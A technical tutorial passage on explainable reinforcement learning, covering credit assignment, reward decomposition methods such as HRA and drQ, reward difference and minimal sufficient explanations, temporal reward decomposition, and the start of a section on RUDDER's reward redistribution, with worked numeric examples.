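# Explaining what a reinforcement learning agent gives credit to: reward decomposition and attribution

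## What credit assignment is and what it means to make it readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives from the environment after an action, and the agent's designers decide what earns it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build agents that play Atari games and Go, steer stratospheric balloons and, more recently, reason through mathematics problems in words.

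Rewards often come long after the actions that led to them. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss after a hundred moves or more, and the result doesn't show which moves decided it. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much of the result each earlier action deserves. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, and Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as the problem of learning, from limited experience, how much influence an action has over an outcome. They add that researchers agree on the informal idea but define it mathematically in different ways. This makes it unclear which quantity to display when someone wants to make an agent's credit assignment readable to a person.

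### A robot, a key and a door

In a standard test of credit assignment, an agent must collect a key and later use it to open a door. We can introduce the vocabulary with a tiny version. A robot starts in a room with a key on the floor, which it can pick up or leave. It then walks down a corridor for three steps, collecting a piece of litter at each one. At the end, its only available action is to push a door, which opens only if the robot has the key. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each piece of litter and 10 for opening the door.

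The state is the robot's situation, meaning where it stands and whether it holds the key. The policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor sets how much less they count. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward four steps away counts for about 66% of its full value.

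| Step | Event | Reward with key | Reward without key | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes or leaves the key | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Litter | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Litter | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Litter | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |
| 4 | Pushes the door | 10 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Return from step 0 | | 9.00 | 2.44 | |

The Q-value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action in the current state and then follows its policy. Picking up the key has a Q-value of 9.00 and leaving it has a Q-value of 2.44, so a robot choosing the action with the higher Q-value would pick up the key.

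At the start it knows neither. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms for finding them, begins with arbitrary estimates, such as zero, and corrects them as the robot moves. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The first time the robot stumbles through the door, the door reward raises only the estimate for pushing the door. On the next successful run, it also raises the estimate for the step before. In this simplest form of the algorithm, the door reward first affects the estimate for picking up the key on the fifth success. With a corridor of a hundred steps, that would happen on the hundred-and-second. Pignatelli and colleagues note that most methods similarly use closeness in time as a proxy for cause, so they strengthen actions near the goal even when an early action alone was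 responsible.

Many agents use two networks. The policy picks the actions, and the critic estimates values, which are used to train the policy.

A Q-value measures how much reward lies ahead, and the action being evaluated may have had little to do with that reward, so a finished Q-value can be a poor measure of the credit an action has earned. Along the robot's successful run, the Q-values are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 10. The lowest belongs to picking up the key, the only decision that determined whether the robot got the door reward. Pushing the door has a value of 10, even though the robot had no alternative at that point.

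The advantage comes closer to measuring credit. It is the Q-value of an action minus the average value of the actions the policy might take in that state. If the robot takes the key half the time, picking it up has an advantage of 3.28 and pushing the door has an advantage of zero. The advantage still depends on the rest of the policy, since a key is worthless to a robot that never goes on to the door. People use Q-values as a measure of credit mostly because they are easier to learn. Q-values capture a statistical association between actions and outcomes, whereas causal influence would be more robust but is notoriously hard to extract from experience.

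### Looking forward and looking back

Suppose an overseer (a developer, operator or lay user who has to predict, check or correct the agent) sees only the figure 9.00. It could come from a robot on its way to a locked door or from one standing over a heap of litter worth 9. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The car may have swerved to get nearer the goal or to avoid a crash, but the Q-value of swerving is a single total that doesn't show which. The paper also mentions an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward adds up more than ten components, including kills, deaths and net worth.

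A Q-value also doesn't show when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values are close, even though the upper route gives no reward until the end and the lower one starts giving reward almost at once. The drone prefers the coins only because of the discount, and nobody could work that out from the two Q-values.

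A forward explanation breaks such a forecast into its parts. For the robot about to pick up the key, it would show 6.56 from the door, four steps away, and 2.44 from litter on the way. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to explain agents to people. The system splits Q-values both by kind of reward and by time, and the paper presents the two splits as complementary. In this field, saying that an agent "expects" a reward means only that its value function outputs a number for it.

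A backward explanation starts from a reward the agent has already received and divides the credit for it among earlier events. After the robot's successful run, it would credit the door's 10 points to the pick-up at step 0 and none of them to the litter.

Forward and backward explanations can differ. If the lock has jammed since training, the robot's forecast at step 0 still includes 6.56 from the door, but no door reward ever comes, so a backward explanation has none to divide. An overseer needs the forecast to catch that mistake beforehand. To learn how the robot picked up an odd habit, it is probably better to trace the rewards it received in training. The terms are easy to confuse because "temporal credit assignment" is the backward problem and "temporal reward decomposition" is a forward readout.

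### Where the numbers come from

An explanation in either direction has to take its numbers from somewhere, and it makes a large difference where.

An explanation may show the value estimates the agent uses to choose its actions. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network outputs a Q-value for each action and the agent takes the action with the highest one, so the overseer sees the quantities that determined the choice. In an algorithm such as PPO, which is widely used for both games and language models, a critic estimates value to help train the policy, but the policy can then act without it. The critic's estimates therefore show what guided the training, but not necessarily why the policy acts as it does now.

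A second possibility is to display the training signal, which is the advantage or other quantity the algorithm attached to each past action when it adjusted the policy. It records how much the algorithm strengthened or weakened the pick-up at step 0 after a particular run.

The numbers may also come from another model, fitted after the agent has finished learning. A common method is to train a small decision tree to imitate the agent's choices. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, calls such explanations post-hoc and reserves "intrinsic" for policies that a person can interpret by design. The problem with post-hoc explanations is fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the agent computes or does. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that even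 a good imitation is an approximation, and that the reader inspects the imitation rather than the agent.

Some methods do not fit clearly on one side. To split a Q-value by kind of reward, a designer usually names the kinds before learning begins, so the parts belong to the agent from the start. Towers and colleagues instead retrain agents that already play well to output rewards step by step. If all goes well, the readout is faithful to the retrained agent, which may differ slightly from the original.

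Of these, only the training signal is credit assignment in the strict sense. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, makes the same distinction, counting as core methods those that change how a learning signal derived from the outcome is spread over actions. Pignatelli and colleagues use the term more broadly and treat the value function or critic as the usual form of a learned assignment. This is reasonable because in Q-learning the estimate for the next state goes directly into the training signal for the present one. Still, a Q-value shown when the agent chooses an action is a forecast, and the robot's row of tens shows how reading it as credit can mislead.

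Zhang also warns against using the single word "credit" for predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution. Causal contribution has a clear test, at least in a simulator: the robot is returned to step 0, it takes the key in one run and leaves it in another, everything afterwards follows the same rules, and the returns are compared. The difference is 6.56. A critic's estimates are proxies for causal credit, and may be poor ones, until someone has checked them against a comparison like this.

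The distinction affects how to read the best-known experiment in the area, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which had 124 participants. One of its two kinds of explanation was a bar chart of the agent's predicted future rewards by type, so anything participants gained from the chart came from a forecast.

### Readable and human-like

Credit assignment is legible if it is shown in terms a person can read, whatever process produced it. It is human-like if it follows the rules, or shows the biases, that psychologists find in human learners. It can have either property without the other. For example, a program could rerun the robot's corridor ten thousand times with and without the key, which no person would do, and report the result in one simple sentence. Another program might favour recent actions, as people sometimes do, but store what it learned in a million network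 weights that no one can read.

Confusing the two is especially risky when a system learns to explain an agent's actions from examples that people wrote, because its output naturally sounds like human reasoning. Milani and colleagues caution that such rationalisations may be plausible without being valid, and that any trust they create is not based on how the agent decides.

This raises two questions, and the evidence on them is uneven. The first is whether readouts of value or credit give overseers usable predictions. A prediction about the agent, such as a robot's next move, is usable if it is correct and the overseer would not have made it without the explanation.

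It is unclear whether an agent must assign credit in a way that resembles a person's for a readout to work. A readout is always partial, so people fill the gaps from their own sense of what deserves credit, which will mislead them if the agent learned by other rules. On the other hand, a readout is meant to supply the numbers so that nobody has to guess the rules. Which consideration matters more is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on how far the overseer has to extrapolate beyond what the readout shows.

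Different kinds of evidence support different claims. A proof can establish that the parts of a value add up to the whole, or that a learning rule arrives at the correct parts, but only under conditions that a large neural network may not meet. Computational checks test fidelity directly. Juozapaitis and colleagues, for example, used a grid world small enough to solve exactly and measured how far each algorithm's learned parts were from the true ones. Neither proofs nor computational checks show whether a reader understands the display. Juozapaitis and colleagues' case studies, aimed at reinforcement learning experts, show that a specialist can find something useful in it, but without a comparison group we can't tell what the same specialist would have found unaided. Only controlled experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them predict what an agent will do, and these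 are scarce. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed, and complained that some measured whether people believed an explanation was useful rather than whether it was. The results of such experiments are also tied to one game, one group of participants and one set of questions. Comparisons with human learning can establish whether an agent's rules resemble ours, but not whether the resemblance helps anyone predict the agent's behavior. Research on language models mainly provides evidence about scale. According to Zhang, the record of a single task by a language-model agent routinely runs to 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), often with one reward at the end, and a readout that works for a five-step corridor may not work at that length.

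## Theory: splitting expected reward by kind and by time

The robot's forecast of 9.00 for picking up the key splits into 6.56 from the door and 2.44 from litter. Those parts came from a table of the rewards ahead, but a learning agent has no such table and has to estimate each part from experience. An overseer can rely on the estimates only if they add up to the number the agent uses to choose its actions. Whether they do depends on one detail of the learning rule.

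### When the parts add up

Suppose the designer writes the reward as a sum of named components, such as a fuel cost and a crash penalty. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected discounted total of component c alone, after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The full Q-value is the sum over all components:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Reward decomposition means learning a separate Q_c for each reward component. The identity holds because the return is a sum of rewards, each reward is a sum of components, and the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. This last property, called linearity of expectation, holds even for quantities that depend on each other. A lander that burns more fuel may crash less often, but the expected total of its fuel and crash penalties is still the sum of the two expected penalties.

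The identity requires all the components to share one discount factor and one policy. The Q-value on the left averages over the futures that one policy produces, so each term on the right must average over the same futures. If the fuel estimate assumes a pilot who saves fuel and the crash estimate assumes a pilot who avoids risk, their sum is not the Q-value of either pilot's policy.

A small example shows how badly this can go wrong. An agent stands between two exits. Going left ends the episode with gold worth 10, and going right ends it with treasure worth 15. The agent can also wait a step for no reward. The best plan is to go right immediately, which is worth 15. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting once and then going right is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5.

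### Three learning rules

After each step the agent knows the action a it took in state s, the reward r_c it received of each kind, and the next state s′. The three algorithms in this area all move the estimate Q_c(s, a) a little towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor. They differ only in a′, the action that the estimate assumes will come next.

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave each component its own estimator and let a′ be the best action for that component alone. An agent with this hybrid reward architecture (HRA) adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest sum. In the example, the gold estimate for waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9, calculated as if the agent will go left afterward. The treasure estimate is 13.5, calculated as if the agent will go right. The sum is 22.5, which is higher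 than the value of either exit, so the agent waits. The estimates are the same at every step, so it waits forever.

| Action | HRA: gold | HRA: treasure | HRA: sum | drQ: gold | drQ: treasure | drQ: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait | 9 | 13.5 | **22.5** | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

(The columns for drQ belong to the third algorithm, below.)

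*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor and traces it to the order of two operations. HRA takes the largest value of each component and then adds those values, when it should add the components for each action and then take the largest sum. Its result is too high whenever the components disagree about the best action. With two exits worth r1 and r2, waiting looks best if the discount factor γ is greater than both r1/(r1 + r2) and r2/(r1 + r2). In the example, these thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6, well below the γ of 0.9. If γ were 0.5, waiting would be worth only 12.5 and the agent would go right.

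Laroche and colleagues describe an agent in a maze with fruit on three sides and a wall on the fourth. For any discount factor between 0.5 and 1, it walks into the wall indefinitely, because each move towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. This can happen without an explicit waiting action, and choosing at random between equally good options wouldn't fix it, because the options aren't tied. They prove that attractors can't arise in a deterministic task if the agent can undo every action, no reward is negative, and the discount factor γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions, that limit is 1/3, which few designers could accept because a reward ten steps away would keep only about 1/59,000 of its value.

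Van Seijen and colleagues knew that the HRA sum generally differs from the true Q-value, but they wanted faster learning. A separate estimator for each component speeds up learning because it can ignore most of the state. An estimator for one piece of fruit, for example, needs only the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there. The team reported above-human scores on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. Good performance isn't evidence that the components are right, because an agent can play well with components that would mislead a reader.

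They also tried a version in which every component assumes the agent will act at random from the next step on. All the components then share a policy, and their sum is exact. In the two-exit example, the estimates for waiting are 4.29 for gold and 6.43 for treasure, and the agent correctly goes right. But these estimates are for an agent that moves at random, and the agent the overseer is watching doesn't. Laroche and colleagues add that the random assumption makes an agent too cautious near danger, since its estimates include the mistakes a random policy would make.

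Decomposed SARSA sets a′ to the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars (2003) developed the idea in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* for a system of subagents, each with its own reward. The subagents send their Q-values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. The system reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent learns with the older SARSA algorithm, but not if each uses ordinary Q-learning, as in HRA. Treating each subagent as a reward component turns this into a method of reward decomposition.

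The parts now add up because they all describe the agent's actual behaviour. During training, though, that behaviour includes exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes a random action to find out what the alternatives are worth. Suppose the agent in the example explores on 10% of steps, choosing equally among its three actions. It will occasionally go left after waiting, so decomposed SARSA gives waiting 0.31 of gold and 12.99 of treasure. Designers usually switch exploration off after training. The agent then always goes right, so the 0.31 of gold comes from left moves it no longer makes. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for actions the agent would otherwise rarely try.

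They chose decomposed Q-learning (drQ), which they adapted from an algorithm for teams of cooperating agents. It finds the action with the highest sum of component estimates in the next state and uses that action as a′ for every component. In the example, that action is going right, so waiting gets 0 from gold and 13.5 from treasure. The total of 13.5 is less than the 15 from going right immediately, so the agent goes right. With drQ, unlike decomposed SARSA, the agent can explore during training and still learn the values of the policy it will follow afterwards.

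The same correction appears in work unrelated to explanation. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA's update with that of RD2, a method for speeding up learning. The two are nearly identical, except that RD2 chooses the next action by the sum.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that in drQ, each Q_c converges with probability one to the true value of component c under the optimal policy. The result holds if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning steps shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. These conditions are standard for Q-learning.

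Adding up the drQ updates of all the components gives the ordinary Q-learning update, so the existing convergence proof applies to the total. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components. The usual proof relies on each update being a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between the estimates and their correct values by at least a fixed factor. Early in learning, this fails for a single drQ component because a′ depends on all the other components, which are still changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that each component's update becomes a contraction after a finite number of updates. Roughly speaking, once the total is accurate enough, the best action stops changing, and each component's values then only have to be estimated for a fixed policy.

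The argument is more complicated if there is more than one optimal policy. If the gold were also worth 15, waiting would be worth 13.5 in total, but that could be all gold or all treasure, depending on how the agent breaks the tie. Near-ties are a more practical concern. If the gold were worth 14.9, a small estimation error could change which exit the agent prefers. The forecast for waiting would then switch from all treasure to all gold, while the total would hardly change. The parts of a Q-value can therefore be much less stable than the Q-value itself, even when the learning rule is sound.

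The proof also applies only to agents that use a table, storing a separate number for every action in every state. Laroche and colleagues tested their methods on Pac-Boy, a game with fruit and two ghosts in an 11-by-11 maze. Even this small game has about 10^28 states. Agents for such tasks use neural networks, which estimate values for unseen states and make errors.

Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore built drDQN, a neural-network version based on DQN. Each component has its own network, though the networks may share their early layers. The agent stores its experiences and trains on random batches of them. For each experience, it uses a slowly updated copy of the networks to pick the next action with the highest total value across components, then uses that action to compute a separate training target for each component. The update rule is the same as in the tabular version, but the theorem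 no longer applies, so we have to measure how close the learned components are to the true ones.

Another drawback of drQ is that its gold estimator can't ignore the treasure, as HRA's can. It has to predict whether the agent will go for the gold, which depends on what other rewards are available. Laroche and colleagues studied a similar method, empathic planning, which also values each component under the policy that maximises the sum. It reaches the optimal solution if every component has access to the full state, but they had no guarantee of convergence when each has access only to its own part. Accurate component values may therefore require giving up some of the speed that attracted van Seijen and colleagues to decomposition.

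### Comparing two actions

An overseer often wants to know why the agent prefers one action to another. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, proposed answering with a reward difference explanation (RDX), which subtracts the component values of one action from those of the other:

Δ_c(s, a1, a2) = Q_c(s, a1) − Q_c(s, a2)

A positive Δ_c favors a1 and a negative one favors a2. The differences add up to the agent's overall preference, and a bar chart can show them with one bar per component.

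In the two-exit example, the RDX for going right rather than waiting is 0 for gold and +1.5 for treasure under drQ. This is correct, since waiting only delays the treasure. Under HRA it is −9 for gold and +1.5 for treasure. An overseer reading that chart would conclude that the agent waits to get the gold, which it never collects. The chart is wrong about what will happen, but it does reflect the numbers that drive the HRA agent's choice, so a developer could use it to find the fault.

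With ten or more components, an RDX becomes hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only the differences needed to prove that a1 comes out ahead. In the version by Juozapaitis and colleagues, the first step is to add up everything that counts against a1:

d = the sum of |Δ_c| over all components with Δ_c < 0

The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs this:

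MSX⁺ = the smallest set M for which Σ_{c in M} Δ_c > d

It is easy to compute. Starting with the largest advantage, one adds the next largest until the total exceeds d.

The negative part answers a follow-up question: why are all of these advantages necessary? Let v be the total of MSX⁺ without its smallest member. Then:

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M for which Σ_{c in M} (−Δ_c) > v

If the six differences are +6, +4, +1, −7, −0.5 and −0.5, the disadvantages add up to d = 8. The +6 alone doesn't exceed 8, but +6 and +4 make 10, so they form MSX⁺. Without the +4, only v = 6 would remain, which the −7 alone outweighs, so MSX⁻ contains just the −7. The overseer sees +6 and +4 against −7 and can ignore the other three bars.

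If every difference is positive, a1 has no disadvantages to outweigh, so both sets are empty. If every component is needed, the MSX is as long as the RDX. When several sets are equally small, Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the largest total.

An MSX shows which action is ahead, but not by how much. In the example, the agent prefers a1 by 3 points. If the +1 were +3.9, the agent would prefer a1 by 5.9 points, but the MSX would stay the same. An overseer who wants to know whether the choice was close also needs the total difference.

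Erwig and colleagues illustrated the idea with a grid in which an agent collects fruit and tries to avoid random lightning strikes. The reward has nine components, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. Three fruits were enough to explain moving right rather than up, because their combined advantage of 0.22 outweighed disadvantages totaling 0.20. For moving right rather than left, a 0.14 advantage from one fruit outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. A single component was enough for the vast majority of action pairs. However, they built the grid for this illustration, and its rewards come mostly from separate objects in separate places. Explanations may be longer where every action affects most of the components.

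Comparing only two actions also keeps the explanation short. Earlier work in automated planning required a minimal sufficient explanation to prove that the chosen action was better than every alternative. If the action beats one alternative on fuel and another on safety, such an explanation has to include both reasons.

### Splitting by time

Reward components show what the agent expects to gain, but not when. Towers and colleagues add the timing with temporal reward decomposition (TRD). For each action, the network outputs N + 1 numbers instead of one. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. Together they add up to the Q-value, again by linearity of expectation.

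For the drone choosing between a treasure chest worth 4 and four coins worth 1 each, the lists are:

| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Down minus up | 0 | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.86 | −2.45 | +0.26 |

The bottom row is like an RDX, but it splits the difference by step instead of by component. The lower route is ahead for three steps, then loses nearly all of its lead at the step with the chest.

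Nobody can recover these lists from the Q-values alone, because many different lists have the same total. A Q-value of 3.26 could come from the chest four steps away, a single reward of 3.26 right now, or a reward of 0.163 at every step forever. Components have the same problem, since a value of 13.5 could stand for gold or treasure. A developer who wants the parts has to train something to produce them, which is why Towers and colleagues retrain existing agents, using the original agent as a teacher.

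A reward two steps ahead of the next state is three steps ahead of the present one, so training shifts the next state's predictions by one step. After each move, the algorithm takes the list for the best action in the next state, multiplies every entry by the discount factor and moves it one place to the right. The reward the agent has just received goes into the empty first place. The last two entries both then cover the distant future, so the algorithm adds them together. The result is the target for the present state, and the loss is the squared error between prediction and target, entry by entry.

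For example, the drone's first move down earns nothing and brings the drone within reach of the coins. From there the correct list is 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, with 0 for everything later. Multiplying each number by 0.95 and shifting the list one step later gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, which is the row for the lower route in the table.

As in drQ, the best next action is the one with the highest total, and every entry uses that action, so the entries all describe one policy. Towers and colleagues found that a simpler approach, adding up the outputs and training only the total, doesn't produce the right list, which is expected, since any list with the right total would have the same loss.

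A long list needs a large output layer. Grouping steps lets a list of the same length cover more time. Thirty steps can take thirty single entries or six entries of five steps each, plus the remainder. For the drone, pairs of steps give 0, 0 and 3.26 for the upper route and 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81 for the lower one. These values don't show which step within a pair brings the reward.

The discount factor also affects how much an overseer can learn from the list. For their Atari agents, Towers and colleagues used 40 single steps and a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent earned the same reward at every step, about 67% of its Q-value would come from beyond the fortieth step. The list would combine all of that into its final entry, so an overseer couldn't see when the agent expected most of its reward.

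### Combining kind and time

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, forecast any quantity that the overseer cares about, step by step. They call the forecast for a given step an expected future outcome. The outcome may be the whole reward, one component of it, or an event such as running out of fuel. If R_{h,c}(s, a) is the expected reward of type c after h steps, the Q-value is a double sum:

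Q(s, a) = Σ_h γ^h Σ_c R_{h,c}(s, a)

For the robot that picks up the key, the result is a small grid:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litter | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 2.44 |
| Door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Total | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 6.56 | 9.00 |

The right-hand column is the split by kind and the bottom row is the split by time. The grid contains more information than the two splits together, since neither shows that all of the door's reward comes at step 4. The grid also grows quickly. Ten components over 40 steps make 400 numbers for each action, so a designer would have to decide what to leave out.

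Event probabilities may be easier to interpret than expected rewards. Ruggeri and colleagues use a simulated taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping the passenger off, but loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Suppose the expected reward at some step is about 5 points lower for one action than for another. The chance of running out of fuel could be 5 percentage points higher, or the chance of a drop-off could be 25 percentage points lower, and an overseer would care a great deal which it was. A list of event probabilities distinguishes these cases. If the events cover every possibility without overlapping and each has a fixed reward, multiplying each event's probability by its reward and adding the results gives the expected reward at each step.

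Each move in the taxi example has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, and it uses fuel either way. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast shows a likely pick-up at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10, without refuelling. With 9 units, it shows refuelling between steps 4 and 12 and a pick-up only from step 18. Comparing the two forecasts shows, before the taxi moves, that one unit less fuel changes the plan to refuelling before the pick-up.

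To learn these forecasts, Ruggeri and colleagues estimate the expected return over the next step, the next two steps, and so on up to a chosen horizon, with each estimate building on the one before. Subtracting each total from the next gives the contribution of each step. On the drone's lower route, the running totals are 0, 0.95, 1.85, 2.71 and 3.52. The difference between the second and third is 0.90, and undoing the discount gives 1, the value of the second coin.

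They prove that the running totals converge to the correct values in the tabular case, under much the same conditions as the drQ theorem. The proof works up one horizon at a time and is simpler than the one for drQ because the policy to be explained is already fixed.

They also claim that no method can learn the step-by-step forecasts directly from data gathered under a different policy, which is why they derive them from running totals. This claim seems too strong. It is true of methods that wait h steps and record the outcome, since the outcome depends on the policy that gathered the data. The shifted loss of Towers and colleagues avoids the problem when each entry covers a single step, because it uses only one step of recorded data and its own estimates for the rest.

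The running totals stop at the horizon, so the explanation omits any later rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the omitted part is at most γ^H/(1 − γ) for a horizon of H steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is 0.42 at 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit doesn't fall below 1 until 459 steps.

Both methods also lose the connections between steps, since each entry is a separate average. For example, a forecast might show a 50% chance of refuelling at step 5 and a 50% chance of a drop-off at step 10. The taxi may drop the passenger off at step 10 only when it has skipped refuelling, or the two events may be unrelated. The forecast is the same in both cases, so an overseer can't use it to tell what the taxi will do after refuelling.

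### Where the names come from

Every result so far treats a component as an index, c, so the proofs hold whatever c is called and whether or not the split makes sense. Suppose that in the two-exit task the "gold" component is 10 for going left and 100 for going right, and the "treasure" component is −85 for going right. The totals are still 10 and 15, so the agent behaves as before, and drQ still converges to the correct value of each component. But the RDX for going right rather than left now shows +90 for gold and −85 for treasure, when a sensible split would show −10 and +15. Both pairs sum to +5, which is all the proof guarantees.

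The division of reward into kinds usually comes from the designer. In the system by Erwig and colleagues, a programmer labels each reward in the code, and the agent still learns to maximise the total. This takes little work, because anyone who writes a reward function has already thought about what should earn reward, but it requires access to the code before training.

The designer still has to choose how finely to divide the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues note that the reward can be split in infinitely many ways, and they recommend components that each depend on few features of the state, because these are easier to learn. Such a split may be better for training a network than for explaining its choices to a person. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, they divided the task into hundreds of parts.

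The choice also changes the explanation. Suppose the +6 in the earlier example were the combined value of two fruits, and the designer had given each its own component worth +3. The MSX would then consist of +4, +3, +3, −7 and one of the −0.5s. It would grow from three bars to five, although the agent and the task would be the same. An overseer should therefore be careful about treating an MSX as a list of the agent's most important reasons, since a reason can drop out or move down the list just because the designer divided it up.

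If nobody has named the components, an algorithm can try to find them from the total reward. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) starts with the problem that useless splits also add up to the total reward. In its example, an agent in a grid world gains reward for reaching a treasure and loses reward for bumping into a monster. One could split the total into two equal halves or into the whole reward and zero, or add an arbitrary quantity to one part and subtract it from the other.

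RD2 rules these out with two principles. Each component should depend on as little information about the state as possible, and each should depend on something that the others don't. Equal halves fail because both depend on everything, and a component that is always zero fails because it depends on nothing. In practice, the algorithm learns a mask for each component to hide parts of the state. The training penalises masks that let through too much or overlap too much, as well as components that don't add up to the observed reward.

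In the treasure and monster world, RD2 found the intended split using only the total reward. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the rewards of +2 and −2 summed to zero, but RD2 predicted separate rewards of 1.92 and −1.84. In the Atari game *UpNDown*, one component responded when the agent's car jumped on another car, and the other responded mainly when the agent's car hit a flag.

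RD2 still outputs only "component 1" and "component 2", and swapping them would satisfy the principles equally well. A person has to watch the game and decide that component 1 means jumping on cars. That name is a hypothesis about what the network has learned, and it could be wrong in situations the person hasn't seen. The principles also separate rewards by the information they depend on, which may not match the distinctions people care about. If the penalties for speeding and for an uncomfortable ride both depended only on the car's speed, RD2 would have no basis for separating them.

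In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to plain reward decomposition: a bar labelled "treasure" doesn't show which parts of the state the agent used to estimate that reward. Their method learns a set of factors from the state and links a subset of them to each reward component. Each subset should contain enough information to predict its component's reward, leave out what is irrelevant, and overlap as little as possible with the other subsets. An overseer could then see what the agent expects and which parts of the state it based that expectation on.

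In their tests of Q-learning, however, Lu and colleagues supplied the reward components in advance and left learning them together with the policy to future work. They feared that poor factors would hold back the policy, which would then produce uninformative data for learning the factors. So the designers still named the components in those tests. Some of the agents also estimate each component from its own factors alone, a case where Laroche and colleagues had no guarantee of convergence.

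A language model can also supply the names. In *TalkToAgent*, a model reads the code of the reward function, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the function to return each part separately. Another model checks the new code, and a third suggests corrections if something fails. This works for an already trained agent and produces names in ordinary language.

The agent has still learned only the total, though, and nobody can split that afterwards. The system therefore runs the trained policy in a simulator and adds up the rewritten rewards. This forecast shows what happens in the simulator, which may differ from what the agent's critic predicts. The simulation also follows the most probable future. Ruggeri and colleagues object to that approach in general because it can miss a large share of the outcomes when chance plays a role.

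The test case was a set of four connected water tanks. Its reward has one penalty for each of the two tanks whose level the agent must control and a small penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. Each penalty is already a separate term in the formula, so this reward is about as easy to split as any. The accuracy tests measured whether the explanation system chose the right kind of explanation for a question and whether it could write alternative policies, but they reported no accuracy figure for the component names. A developer can easily check the arithmetic by running the old and new reward functions on the same data and comparing totals, but the totals would still match if the model had swapped the names of the two tanks.

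## Theory: tracing a reward back to past events and states

A backward explanation has to divide a reward among past events and states. One way is to predict the final result at each step of the episode and credit each step with how much it changes the prediction.

### Credit as a change in prediction

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a learning algorithm for tasks with late rewards. The agent plays episodes from start to finish, and the algorithm stores them. A network separate from the policy reads each stored episode and after each step predicts the episode's total reward. This network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory forward from step to step. The algorithm then subtracts each prediction from the next, and the difference becomes the reward for that step. The agent trains on these new rewards instead of the late one, a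 procedure known as reward redistribution.

If g_t is the prediction after step t, the credits are:

h_1 = g_1, and h_t = g_t − g_(t−1) for every later step

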